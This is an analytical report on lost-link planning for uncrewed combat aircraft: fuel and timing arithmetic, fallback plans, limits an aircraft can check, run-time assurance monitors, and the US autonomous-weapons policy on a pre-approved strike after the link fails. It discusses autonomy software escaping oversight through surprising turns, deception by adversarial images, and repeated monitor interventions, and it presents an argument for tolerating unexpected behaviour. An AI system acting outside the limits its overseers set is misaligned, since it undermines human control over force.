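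| Decoy | Complete its path, then go home or end the flight | It attracts attention without needing a link | If it is late, it draws fire towards friendly aircraft |

If jamming stops A from hearing the fighter but the fighter still receives A's reports, A is more useful on its search track than on the way home. If neither can hear the other, the team can't use what A detects until A returns or regains contact, so there is less reason to leave A in danger.

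### Fuel, time and height

At 14:20, aircraft B has 900 kg of fuel and burns 20 kg a minute. It needs 400 kg to return and must keep 150 kg in reserve. That leaves 900 − 400 − 150 = 350 kg, which lasts 350 ÷ 20 = 17.5 minutes, so B must turn for home by 14:37:30.

A rejoin briefed for 14:45 is impossible within those limits, because by then B would have 400 kg of fuel, enough to reach the runway but with no reserve. At 14:35 it would have 600 kg, so it could wait 2.5 minutes for the fighter.

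That is a short wait for a fast jet. An aircraft's turning radius is v² ÷ (g × tan(bank angle)), where v is its speed and g is gravitational acceleration. At 250 metres per second and 30 degrees of bank, B takes more than four and a half minutes to fly a full circle, which is 22 km across. It would have to leave after about half a turn, on the far side from where it started. If B slows to 150 metres per second, the circle is 8 km across and takes under three minutes. The briefing should therefore give a speed and a time over the rendezvous point, as well as its location.

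The calculation also assumes that the rendezvous is no farther from base than B was at 14:20. If B flew directly away from base, each minute outbound would add a minute to the trip home, and the 17.5 minutes would shrink to 8.75. On the 300 km return, which takes 20 minutes at 250 metres per second, a headwind of 25 metres per second would add about 44 kg to the fuel needed and cut the wait at 14:35 from 2.5 minutes to 17 seconds. B should therefore keep recalculating its fuel limit and leave when it reaches that limit. The pilot can use the clock time of 14:37:30 to know when to stop expecting B.

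An operator can help with such problems while the link works. Electronics360's *Lockheed Martin Skunk Works showcases AI-driven mission-contingency management* (2025) describes a test in which ground software responded to simulated fuel problems within seconds and showed an operator several new plans. After the link drops, no operator can choose a plan for B, so the team has to decide before takeoff that the fuel limit overrides the rendezvous. Separate software on the aircraft can enforce that limit.

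Timing alone can't keep the aircraft apart. At 250 metres per second, a five-second error puts an aircraft 1.25 km out of place. Suppose A is due over a point ten seconds before B. If A is five seconds late and B is five seconds early, they arrive together.

Keeping the aircraft at different heights prevents this. The fighter could stay at 9,000 metres, B at 8,400 and A at 7,800. Pressure altimeters need neither a datalink nor satellites, but all three aircraft must use the same pressure setting, since a difference of 10 hectopascals shifts the reading by about 80 metres. The assigned heights should be close to those the aircraft already use. Otherwise, one may climb or descend through another's height just after the link fails, so the briefing must set the order in which they move.

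### The plan on one page

An uncrewed jet can already load a plan that lists actions and times. Ceder (2026), in *Navy successfully tests new autonomous aircraft feature aimed at simplifying mission planning*, reports that Navy staff gave an MQ-20 such a plan and the aircraft carried it out. The plan below for the hypothetical team also lists actions and times. Each aircraft keeps its assigned height until it starts its landing approach, and the trigger time is when its lost-link timer runs out.

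| Trigger | Action | Place | Time | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B loses the link before 14:10 (transit) | Hold | A at point K, B at point L, 40 km apart | Until 14:15 | Fly home |
| A loses it from 14:10 to 14:35 (approach or engagement) | Finish the search and leave | Search area, then southern route | Leave at 14:30, or at once if later | Fly home |
| B loses it from 14:10 to 14:25 (approach) | Turn away from the fighter and go to the rendezvous | Point R | Over R at 14:35 | Join the fighter, or fly home at the fuel limit or 14:37:30, whichever comes first |
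| B loses it from 14:25 to 14:35 (engagement) | Turn away from the fighter and withdraw | Northern route | At once | Fly home |
| A or B loses it after 14:35 (return) | Fly home | Separate lanes of the return corridor | In its briefed entry window | Land, or pass to the recovery crew |
| The fighter loses A or B after 14:10 | Continue without relying on the missing aircraft | 9,000 metres, clear of both routes | Action at 14:30, over R at 14:35 | Leave R by 14:37:30 |
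| A or B can't reach a runway | End the flight | Agreed empty area | Before fuel runs out | None |

The fuel limit overrides every other row. If contact is regained, a valid new order can replace the plan under the rules for regained contact. The fighter needs its own row because the CCA plans depend on where its pilot goes.

A common fault is to send two aircraft to the same point, often because a planner copied a waypoint from one plan into the other. Checking each plan alone won't reveal this, so someone has to draw all the routes on one map with their times and altitudes. Another fault is a plan with no end, such as "hold until contact returns". Two plans can also form a loop, in which an aircraft leaves a hold to look for the fighter, fails to find it and returns to the hold. A limit on the number of attempts, like the one in *DesCert*, breaks the loop.

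Other faults appear at the time when one row of the table gives way to the next. If the link fails close to 14:25, B's timer may run out at 14:24:58 and the fighter's at 14:25:01, so the pilot looks up a different row from the one B is flying. Both of B's rows in the table begin with the same turn away from the fighter, which keeps the two aircraft apart whichever row applies. The pilot still can't be sure that B will be at R, and shouldn't need B there.

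A plan may also depend on something the aircraft can't observe, as in "leave when the lead leaves", or it may send the aircraft home through a corridor that friendly air defences have closed. Finally, a plan may be too long to use. If each of eight CCA had its own six rows, the pilot would have 48 rows to remember. Aircraft with the same role can share a row and differ only in their points and heights.

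## Setting limits on what the aircraft may do by itself

The fallback plan gives aircraft A an area to search and a time to leave it. The aircraft's software still decides which way to turn, how high to fly and when to use the radar. A human wingman would make those choices within limits set by the mission objective, the rules of engagement, the special instructions and the lead's briefing. Software can follow these only where someone has turned them into conditions it can check.

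### From orders to checkable limits

A limit is checkable if the aircraft can compare something it measures with a number or a list. The settings below are for A, whose search area is 30 km long and 20 km wide.

| Limit | Setting for A | Where a human wingman would find it | What A needs to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Stay inside the search area until departure | Mission objective, special instructions | Its position and the likely error |
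| Altitude block | 7,600 to 8,000 metres | Briefing | Pressure altitude, on the agreed setting |
| Time window | Leave at 14:30 | Briefing | A clock |
| Fuel floor | Leave with enough to get home, plus a reserve | Special instructions, briefing | Fuel, distance and wind |
| Separation | At least 500 metres from any other aircraft | Briefing | The other aircraft's position |
| Permitted tasks | Search, track, record, go home | Mission objective, rules of engagement | The name of each task before it starts |
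| Emitters | Radar on, transponder off | Special instructions | The state of each transmitter |
| Expiry | Permission to use the radar ends at 14:30 | Rules of engagement, briefing | A clock |

The expiry time matters because the pilot can't withdraw a permission once the link has failed. It should be a clock time rather than a duration. If the pilot allowed radar use "for ten minutes" and a relay delayed the message by 40 seconds, A's permission would end 40 seconds later than the pilot expected.

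The separation limit is the only one in the table that requires A to know where another aircraft is. Without a datalink, A has only the fighter's last reported position and whatever its own sensors detect. The altitude blocks then provide most of the separation, because A can check its own height without knowing where the fighter is.

Special instructions are the easiest source to translate because they consist mostly of routes, heights, times and codes. The briefing is harder. Its times and places translate well, but a programmer has to find out everything a briefer means by "standard".

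The mission objective is hard to translate into code because it describes a purpose. Suppose A is searching for air defence radars so that other aircraft can avoid them. A programmer might turn this into "scan 95% of the area", but A could do that and still miss a radar that the enemy had switched off for ten minutes. A wingman who knew the purpose might go back and check a likely site again.

Some rules of engagement are simple to check, such as a line that no aircraft may cross. Others require judgements about evidence on which experienced pilots can disagree, such as whether an approaching aircraft shows hostile intent or whether a response is proportionate. The planner can leave tasks that need such judgements off the list of permitted tasks, which matters most for the use of weapons.

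### Giving tasks by name

The aircraft needs a task as well as limits on what it may do. Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002), in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*, borrowed a method from team sports. A captain calls a "play", a named plan with a goal and a set of acceptable behaviours for each player. The call can be very short because everyone has already learned the play. The work was part of a US military research programme that aimed to let one person control five or more uncrewed combat aircraft.

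The software holds each play as a hierarchy of tasks. For example, a "ground attack" play must include flying in, attacking the target and flying out, and may include suppressing the air defences. A person has to supply the target, but the software may choose the route. In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller describes a prototype with an "airfield denial" play, for which the planner has to give a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The planner could produce a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections.

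Miller and Parasuraman (2007) argued in *Designing Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* that the person and the machine need to share this hierarchy, so that the person can delegate at whatever level of detail suits the moment. *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005) reports three experiments in which people supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag, using plays, manual waypoints or both. The players directed their robots throughout, so the experiments are better evidence for using plays to give orders than for relying on plays when orders cannot get through.

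Miller distinguishes five ways to delegate. In the first four in the table below, the subordinate must either comply or report that it can't. An aircraft that has lost communications can't report, so the planner has to write a substitute for each report.

| What the lead provides | Example for A | If A can't comply or report |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Locate every active radar in the area | Leave at 14:30 with what it has found |
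| A plan | Fly four search legs in order | Skip the blocked leg and fly the next |
| A prohibition | Don't cross the northern edge | Follow the priority order for conflicting limits |
| A required step | Leave through point S | Leave through point T |
| A policy | Prefer staying hidden to finding more radars | No report is due, so use the policy to rank the options |

Plays can combine what Penney calls directive control, which gives exact orders such as "leave through point S at 14:30", with what she calls descriptive control, which states an objective such as "locate every active radar". The Navy's December 2025 demonstration used a similar mix. According to Southern Maryland News Net's *U.S. Navy Demonstrates AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, a simulated F/A-18 fighter directed two real target drones to defend set patrol locations, and the drones responded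 by themselves when simulated enemy aircraft approached.

A descriptive order can produce a result that the lead didn't expect. Penney gives the example of a company's simulation in which a swarm of autonomous aircraft flew to its target in a large group, accepting losses on the outside so that the aircraft on the inside would get through. The swarm achieved its objective, but a lead who needed the outer aircraft for a later task would have wanted a limit on losses.

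She also says that software is most likely to need exact orders in confusing situations, when the pilot is too busy to give them. If the link is lost, the pilot can no longer choose how exact the orders should be, so the planner has to decide on the ground which parts of each play to specify exactly and which to leave open.

### How a run-time monitor enforces the limits

The software that chooses the aircraft's manoeuvres may be too complex for engineers to prove that it will never break a limit. They can instead add a run-time monitor, a simpler program that checks each command just before the aircraft carries it out.

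*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar system saving a human pilot in May 2016. An F-16 student passed out over Arizona in a turn of nearly 9 g, and the jet dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, in another aircraft, radioed "two recover" three times. During the third call, without any input from the student or the radio, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

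On a CCA, the process could run as follows, many times a second.

1. The main autonomy proposes a command, such as a right turn.
2. The monitor predicts where that command would take the aircraft by the next check.
3. It tests whether a prepared backup manoeuvre could still keep the aircraft within its limits from there.
4. If so, a switch passes the command to the flight controls unchanged.
5. If not, the switch sends the backup manoeuvre instead.
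6. The main autonomy regains control when a stated condition is met, such as the aircraft heading away from the boundary.

The monitor doesn't need information about how the main autonomy reached its decision. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers therefore don't have to verify the monitor again when they change the main software. This would suit the Air Force, which may license mission software from several companies. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the main software, even with a monitor.

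Monitors differ in how much they interfere. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) distinguishes filtering monitors, which slightly adjust a command, from switching monitors, which replace it with a planned manoeuvre. Either kind can return control as soon as the danger has passed. A "latched" monitor keeps control longer, until the aircraft meets specified criteria.

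A monitor that quickly returns control to the main autonomy can cause trouble when there is no link. If a fault in the main autonomy makes A head for the northern edge, the monitor will turn it back and release it, and A will head north again. A pilot with a working link would notice the pattern, but a cut-off aircraft needs a rule, such as ending the search and flying home after the third intervention. Penney proposed separate "executive function" software that would check the health of the main autonomy and could override it or send the aircraft back to base.

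A monitor can also give the main controller more freedom. In *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019), the main controller may leave the region the backup is known to handle if it first shows that its path is safe. For example, the aircraft could fly closer to the boundary than usual once the monitor had checked the whole path, including the turn back.

### Where the turn has to begin

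A monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches the boundary. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall, which hasn't hit the wall yet but can no longer stop in time. The monitor therefore has to find the last point from which the backup manoeuvre still works.

For a level turn, the radius is

r = v² ÷ (g × √(n² − 1))

where v is the speed, g is gravitational acceleration and n is the load factor, the lift on the wings divided by the aircraft's weight. At 250 metres per second in a 3 g turn, n is 3 and the radius is 62,500 ÷ (9.81 × 2.83), or about 2.25 km. An aircraft flying straight at a boundary moves one full radius closer before its track is parallel to the line. If the aircraft takes one second to detect the problem and roll into the turn, it covers another 250 metres. The monitor must therefore act 2.5 km before the line.

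An aircraft that approaches at a shallower angle needs less room. The turn uses r × (1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the aircraft's track and the boundary. At 30 degrees that is about 300 metres, and the one-second delay adds 125 metres, so the monitor can wait until the aircraft is about 430 metres from the line.

The backup also has to turn away from the boundary. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that always makes its emergency turn in the same direction. If it is moving parallel to the boundary, it needs no extra room when the turn leads away from the boundary, but two full turn radii when the turn leads towards it. For A, two radii would be 4.5 km, so its backup should be able to turn either way.

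Wind and inertial drift add to the 2.5 km. A wind of 30 metres per second towards the boundary would push the aircraft nearly half a kilometre further during the delay and the turn. Ten minutes of drift could add another 300 metres. To allow for both, the monitor should act about 3.3 km before the boundary. A heavily loaded aircraft limited to 2 g would have a turn radius of 3.7 km and would need even more room.

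A margin of 2.5 km along each edge leaves an inner rectangle of 25 by 15 km, about 62% of the search area, in which A can fly in any direction without the monitor intervening.

After turning away, the aircraft still needs somewhere safe to go. Hobbs and colleagues suggest a circle that a fixed-wing aircraft can keep flying. At 250 metres per second and 30 degrees of bank, a CCA flies a circle 22 km wide. That doesn't fit in an area 20 km wide, so A would have to slow down first. The circle is also safe only while A has fuel, so the monitor has to check the fuel floor while A circles.

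The monitor needs accurate measurements to enforce the limits. If an opponent's false satellite signals shifted A's measured position by 10 km, the monitor would keep A inside the wrong area, so it needs a second position source to compare with the satellite one. The planner should also prefer limits that depend on simple measurements, such as height, time and fuel, over limits that depend on recognising what a sensor has seen.

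### When two limits conflict

Limits that forbid an action rarely conflict, because an aircraft can obey all of them by keeping its transmitters off and not using its weapons. Conflicts do arise between limits on movement, since the aircraft can't stop in mid-air while someone works out which limit matters more.

Suppose aircraft B reaches the return corridor four minutes before friendly air defences expect it, with 40 kg more fuel than it needs to land with its full reserve of 150 kg. Waiting would burn 20 kg a minute, or 80 kg in total, so B would land with 110 kg. In the one-page fallback plan, the fuel limit overrides everything else, so B would enter the corridor early and the defenders may mistake it for an enemy. Waiting and using 40 kg of the reserve is probably less risky.

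The planner can fix this by splitting the fuel limit in two. Having enough fuel to reach a runway ranks above the corridor time, and keeping the full reserve ranks below it. A complete order for the team's CCAs might be:

1. Avoid the ground and any aircraft that the sensors detect.
2. Stay in the assigned altitude block.
3. Keep enough fuel to reach a runway or the agreed area for ending the flight.
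4. Stay within the permitted area and corridor times.
5. Keep the full fuel reserve.
6. Complete the task.

Miller proposed a different method for situations that a supervisor can't foresee. The supervisor writes a "policy", a set of rules that each assign a value to a good or bad outcome, and the software uses these values to compare its options. One of his applications was dividing communications capacity on a battlefield, where a small gain for one user can fairly make up for a small loss for another.

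Adding up values is risky for safety limits, because enough small gains can outweigh a serious danger. If A earned 10 points for each radar it found and lost 50 for entering the fighter's altitude block, finding six radars would be enough to justify the intrusion. A strict order of priority prevents this. Values can still help A choose between options that obey all the higher limits, such as two search patterns.

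The pilot also needs to know the order. If A detects an unknown aircraft ahead, it may leave its altitude block to avoid a collision, and the pilot should allow for that when flying near A's area.

### The Navy's test with a loaded plan

The US Navy has begun to connect the software its planners already use with the software on an autonomous aircraft. On 10 September 2026, during the Gray Flag exercise at the Point Mugu Sea Range in California, it tested Collaborative Autonomy Mission Planning (CAMP) with an MQ-20. According to AVweb's *Navy Tests Mission Planning for Autonomous Aircraft* (2026), planners set each aircraft's role, timing, authorities and limitations, and CAMP translated these into a format the aircraft could use. The test covered planning, flight and the review afterwards.

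The Navy wants CAMP to work with different aircraft and autonomy software, so that planners don't have to rewrite a plan for each type. This would help a team flying two types of CCA, although two programs could still apply the same limit differently. One might let the aircraft fly right up to an area boundary, while the other might keep it far enough back to turn away.

Accounts of the test differ on how much freedom the software had. In Ceder's account, the aircraft only carried out a list of actions at set times. Seapower Magazine's *GA-ASI, U.S. Navy to Demonstrate Collaborative Autonomous Mission Planning for Simulated Battle* (2026), a General Atomics press release, says that the system gave the software the mission's objectives, constraints and threats, and that the software adapted the plan in real time. Both accounts could be true if the planners fixed the main tasks and times and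 the software adjusted the details. Some of the other participants in the test were simulated.

If the software can change the plan, the pilot needs to know which parts it can't change. The press release lists constraints among the plan's contents but gives no example of the software rejecting an option because it would break one. An earlier release, General Atomics' *GA-ASI Selected by U.S. Navy PMA-281 for Collaborative Autonomy Mission Planning* (2026), said that the project would also demonstrate settings for rules of engagement and for AI decision thresholds, but AVweb's account of the flight doesn't mention either.

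The test showed that planners can give an aircraft its limits before take-off in a form it can load. To show that the limits hold without a pilot, the Navy would have to cut the link and then create a situation that could lead the software to break a limit, such as by placing a target just outside the aircraft's permitted area.

### Fixed scripts or surprising behaviour

When an aircraft follows a fixed script, everyone knows where it will be. This is why controllers in the airport simulation could work around a drone flying against the traffic. But a scripted aircraft can't respond to change, and an opponent can learn the script.

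Search argues that the Air Force should expect surprises from autonomous aircraft and judge each surprise on its merits. Existing procedures treat unexpected behaviour as a fault. He warns that under the stress of combat, operators without better guidance will reject anything they don't understand, including good solutions. He thinks the software is worth paying for because it can improvise, and that if the Air Force won't allow it to, it should buy more remotely controlled drones or missiles instead.

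He bases this partly on his own test flights in autumn 2025, when he was the first Air Force pilot to operate a CCA. On the autonomy software's first live flight in one of these aircraft, it had to hold a height and speed and determine which way to turn to stay inside an area on the map. It made an inappropriate turn, so Search commanded a heading that the team had planned beforehand, to reduce the chance of another unexpected turn that might have caused a collision. An expert on the software was on call throughout.

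A run-time monitor might not have caught that turn. It would have acted near the edge of the aircraft's area if the turn was taking the aircraft out. But if the turn was only in an unexpected direction, it broke no area limit, and the danger came from other aircraft whose crews were relying on a different turn.

Browne, Harp and colleagues, Air Force officers most of whom trained as test pilots, are much more doubtful about autonomy. In *Ready, Fire, Aim* (2025), they argue that combat software would struggle to perceive its surroundings, lack realistic training data and be easy to deceive. They cite a study in which tiny changes to radar images made recognition software misidentify military vehicles, such as tanks, up to 64% of the time. They add that software under this kind of attack often reports high confidence in its wrong answers.

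They wrote before either of the Air Force's CCA types had flown, and several CCAs have since flown together in formation. That progress weakens their broader claim that these problems are close to insurmountable, but it doesn't address their point about deception, which is more serious when nobody is monitoring the aircraft. A pilot with a working link might notice that A is reporting tanks in a lake, but without that link, A would act on its mistake.

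Browne and colleagues also criticise the safest script, which is to return to base. They quote the Secretary of the Air Force as saying in 2024 that a CCA would do this by default if it lost communications, "which takes them out of the fight".

Search's argument is much weaker when the link is down. To judge a surprising action on its merits, the operator has to see it, have time to think about it and be able to stop it. Search could do all three on his own flight, and he acknowledges that combat missions won't have the same controlled conditions. With the link down, the pilot of a fighter 40 km from A may not learn about a surprising turn until A returns.

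Part of his proposal still works, because some of the judging can happen before take-off. He wants manuals to rate how hard a task is for the software, using probabilities from simulation and comparing the conditions in training with those expected on the day. He would also rate a task as harder when the operator has few chances to give commands. A lost link leaves none, so by his method a cut-off aircraft should get the strictest limits and the simplest tasks.

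In his example of a patrol, one corner of the area becomes unavailable. A human pilot adjusts the route with little trouble, but the software may cut across the area to cover more ground. An operator with a link can decide whether the shortcut is a good idea. If the link is lost, whether the aircraft may take it depends on the limits the planner set. A limit at the edge of the area allows the shortcut, so if another aircraft is relying on the patrol to stay near the boundary, the planner has to make the route itself a limit.

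The planner can therefore leave A free wherever no other aircraft depends on its exact movements. A can search its area in any pattern, but its altitude block, departure time, exit point and route home stay fixed. If the pilot knew nothing about A's plan, A could be anywhere in a circle of about 70,000 square kilometres by 14:30. Because A must stay in its area, the pilot has to allow for only 600 square kilometres. The fighter can stay clear of that much airspace, and an opponent can't learn A's path through it by watching earlier flights.

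## What the aircraft may do with weapons when no one can reach it

Aircraft B carries missiles, so its mistakes are more serious than A's. Suppose A has found an enemy air defence radar mounted on a truck. At 14:15 the pilot approves the radar as B's target, with missile release due at 14:30. The link drops at 14:20, so nobody can tell B to stop during the ten minutes before release.

Under the one-page fallback plan, aircraft B never fires, because it turns away from the fighter and heads for the rendezvous. The planner chose this. US policy does not rule out a plan in which B continues the attack, though other rules might.

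### The clause on lost communications

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, sorts weapons by whether an operator must select the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets by itself.

The first version of the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) has one sentence on lost communications. It required designers to ensure that, if communications were degraded or lost, semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms would engage only targets "previously selected by an authorized human operator".

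That wording permits the attack at 14:30. The pilot selected the radar five minutes before the link failed, so B could attack it but could not look for another radar if that one had left. A weapon that didn't meet the clause could still go ahead if three senior officials approved it before formal development and again before fielding.

The Department of Defense reissued the directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), in January 2023 without the clause. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, annotated the new text and marked the changes he thought most significant, but his *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) doesn't mention the missing clause.

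Other provisions now cover most of what it covered. A semi-autonomous weapon avoids senior review only if its makers don't intend it to act autonomously in any mode. B would therefore need review if it had a lost-link mode in which it chose its own targets, much as it would have in 2012. Weapons must also complete an attack within a time and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If they can't, they must end the attack or get further input from the operator. B can't get further input after 14:20, so it would have to end the attack.

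The 2023 text is less strict about faults. The 2012 clause required a design in which, for example, jamming would not trigger a software error that made B attack a truck nobody had selected. In the 2023 version, the Department of Defense lists jamming, spoofing and degraded communications among the causes of "failure", and asks developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. It adds that this doesn't mean minimizing the risk by never attacking anything.

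In June 2026, President Trump ordered a further revision within 90 days, which put the deadline in early September. His order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), does not mention lost communications. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) described the revision as still pending. It is unconfirmed whether the department has issued it since, so a planner has to check which text is in force.

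The memorandum requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor what it does and correct it as needed. Nobody can do either for B once the link is down. The AI must also be "robust", which includes performing outside its intended operating conditions, and that seems to favour an aircraft that can carry on without the link. If the department copies both definitions into the directive, it will have to explain how they apply to an aircraft that nobody can reach.

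### When the aircraft counts as autonomous

If the Air Force wanted B to search for a second radar when the first had gone, B would have an autonomous mode and would need senior review, even if crews hardly ever used that mode. Senior review takes place before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the department's research chief for the first and its acquisition chief for the second.

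The reviewers check, among other things, that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that the design and planned use account for the risk to people and things that are not targets, and that testing covers likely enemy action. Lawyers also review the weapon. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Scharre points out that any one of the reviewing officials can now ask for a waiver, whereas under the 2012 text they had to ask together.

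A software update alone could move B from one class to the other. If a new version of the mission software added a lost-link mode that selected targets, B would need a review that it had not needed before. Somebody therefore has to check every release from every supplier for such a mode.

The public can't tell how the Air Force has classed its CCA. In October 2023, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone or would go through the review. According to Human Rights Watch's criticism of the 2023 directive, a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it.

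Some uses of an autonomous weapon need no senior review, and a few of them suit a CCA.

- Jamming an enemy radar applies non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, so a CCA in the jammer's role can carry on after it loses its link.
- A weapon that an operator supervises may defend a crewed aircraft against a sudden or massed attack, provided that it fires only at equipment.
- Since 2023, such a weapon may also defend an uncrewed vehicle on operations.

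The defensive exemptions may not apply once the link drops. An operator-supervised weapon is designed so that the operator can stop an attack, but after 14:20 nobody in the fighter can stop B. The department doesn't say whether B still counts as supervised then. A planner who wants B to shoot at missiles heading for the fighter during a comm-out period needs a ruling before take-off.

### An approval that is fifteen minutes old

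By 14:30 the pilot's approval is fifteen minutes old, and the pilot has been unable to withdraw it for the last ten. The radar crew may have packed up and left. If packing took five minutes and they then drove at 60 km/h, they could be up to 10 km away, anywhere in a circle of about 310 square kilometres.

Civilians can arrive as well. Someone walking at 5 km/h from a village 1 km away arrives in 12 minutes, so a road that was empty at 14:15 could have people on it by 14:27. A car covers the same distance in about a minute. The pilot's information about the people near a fixed target, such as a bridge or a bunker, goes out of date just as quickly.

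B can look again with its own sensors before it fires, but this check becomes less reliable as the approval gets older. Suppose that B's software recognises the radar 95% of the time when it is there, and mistakes something else for it 5% of the time when it is gone. If there is a 60% chance that the radar has stayed, B confirms the right target in 0.6 × 0.95 = 57% of cases and a wrong one in 0.4 × 0.05 = 2%, so about one confirmed target in 30 is wrong. If the approval is older, or the enemy moves more often, the chance that the radar has stayed might be only 20%. The figures then become 19% and 4%, and about one confirmed target in six is wrong, although the software is just as accurate. These numbers are invented, and a planner would need real ones for the sensor and for the habits of enemy crews.

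| What is there at 14:30 | Is it the target the pilot selected? | What B should do |
|---|---|---|
| The radar, in the same place, with nobody near | Yes | Fire, if the briefing gave permission to continue |
| The radar, 300 metres away, and B watched it move | Yes | Fire only if the permission covers movement |
| A similar radar 6 km away | No, this would be a new selection | Hold fire |
| The radar, with a bus beside it | Yes, but the pilot approved it without the bus | Hold fire |
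| Cloud, so that B can't see the ground | Unknown | Hold fire |
| The radar, which the pilot tried to cancel at 14:22 | Yes, as far as B can tell | Nothing B can measure will reveal the cancellation |

The third row is harder to apply when the approved target is a group of vehicles. The Department of Defense lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and has made clear since 2023 that a type of vehicle is not a group. Scharre considers this the directive's most important clarification, but it still leaves a gap. In an example from Just Security, a swarm of drones is sent against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, or whether the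 commander who approved the original target would answer for an unlawful attack.

The team's own rules may be stricter than the directive. Under the procedure for regaining contact, orders sent before a break expire when the aircraft declares the link lost. With a 30-second timer, B's approval expires at 14:20:30. B could then fire at 14:30 only if the briefing made an exception for targets already approved.

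### Precautions in attack

The law of war imposes further duties, however the Pentagon classifies the aircraft. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets them out most fully. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts that attackers must take feasible precautions to protect civilians. Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

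Many states read "feasible" as what is practicable at the time, taking military as well as humanitarian considerations into account. On one view, the lost link therefore reduces what the duty requires, because the pilot can't verify anything after 14:20, and so can't be expected to, and made a careful decision based on what was known at 14:15.

That argument is stronger for an unexpected loss of communications than for one the briefing covers. The planner expected jamming and chose the aircraft, the target and the length of the permission with that in mind. During planning, it was still feasible to shorten the permission, have B check the site before firing, or have B hold fire. The precautions that count are therefore those the planner could have built in, and the lost link doesn't excuse leaving them out.

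The duty to cancel raises another problem, because something has to "become apparent" to somebody. If B's camera records a bus beside the radar but the software has no category for buses, the information is aboard the aircraft but no person has it, and a lawyer could argue that nothing became apparent. Planners would do better to avoid the question by having B hold fire if it detects anything unexpected near the target, although an enemy who learned of this could protect a radar by parking ordinary trucks around it.

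### Whether B should finish the attack

One military argument for carrying on with the attack is that if B always holds fire when its link drops, an opponent can protect every target within a jammer's range without shooting anything down. Other crews may also be depending on the attack. If B was due to destroy the radar at 14:30 so that crewed aircraft could pass at 14:35, holding fire shifts the danger to those crews, who may not know that the radar is still working.

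Missiles also provide a precedent. A Tomahawk cruise missile can fly for more than an hour towards a fixed target, and early versions had no link for recalling them. The directive classes homing missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous if crews use them in ways that make the seeker likely to find only the selected targets. On this argument, B between 14:20 and 14:30 counts as a missile in the first stage of a long flight.

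The comparison is good for a bunker but poor for a truck, because a truck can move. If the missile takes 90 seconds to reach the radar, a truck at 60 km/h can travel 1.5 km in that time, and a crew can choose a launch point that leaves little else for the seeker to find. In fifteen minutes of continuous driving, the truck can travel 15 km. B can also return home, unlike a missile, so an attack based on doubtful information is harder to justify.

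Weapons makers have handled the same choice in different ways. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a small one-way attack drone, could pursue a selected target after losing the data connection, according to Just Security. Operators flew them for most of the flight and gave up control only for the final dive, so a person had approved the attack seconds earlier. Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision to attack. Under that rule, a drone isn't allowed to attack without a link, even if its software could do so.

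US policy asks for human judgment, but Human Rights Watch wants human control, which it takes to include both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. It objects that the 2023 version of the policy dropped several references to control. A Pentagon official replied that the change was for technical accuracy, since people kept asking how control differed from judgment. B's case shows one difference, because the pilot exercised judgment at 14:15 but lost control at 14:20.

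Human Rights Watch also complains that nobody has defined an "appropriate" level of judgment, and that the policy prohibits no weapon outright. Horowitz described the policy the same way on the second point in 2023, saying that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and instead lays out requirements. The US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level changes with the environment in which the weapon operates. That is reasonable for a policy that covers everything from ships' guns to drones, but it gives the person planning B's sortie very little guidance. Human Rights Watch would ban weapons that by their nature select and attack targets without meaningful human control, along with autonomous weapons that target people. It does not address an aircraft attacking a target that a person chose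 before the link failed, and the ban might or might not cover B's attack.

Britain's Ministry of Defence takes a position close to the American one. Its 2022 policy on military AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It allows people to provide that involvement by setting a weapon's operating limits beforehand, as well as by supervising it live. A narrow permission written before take-off could therefore satisfy the policy.

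Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, said he could see a future in which AI determines what to hit, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). He added that people must first have confidence that it will deliver violence only where they intend. For B, that confidence would have to come from tests with the link cut and the target moved, and no public account describes such tests.

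### Doctrine, draft law and treaty talks in 2026

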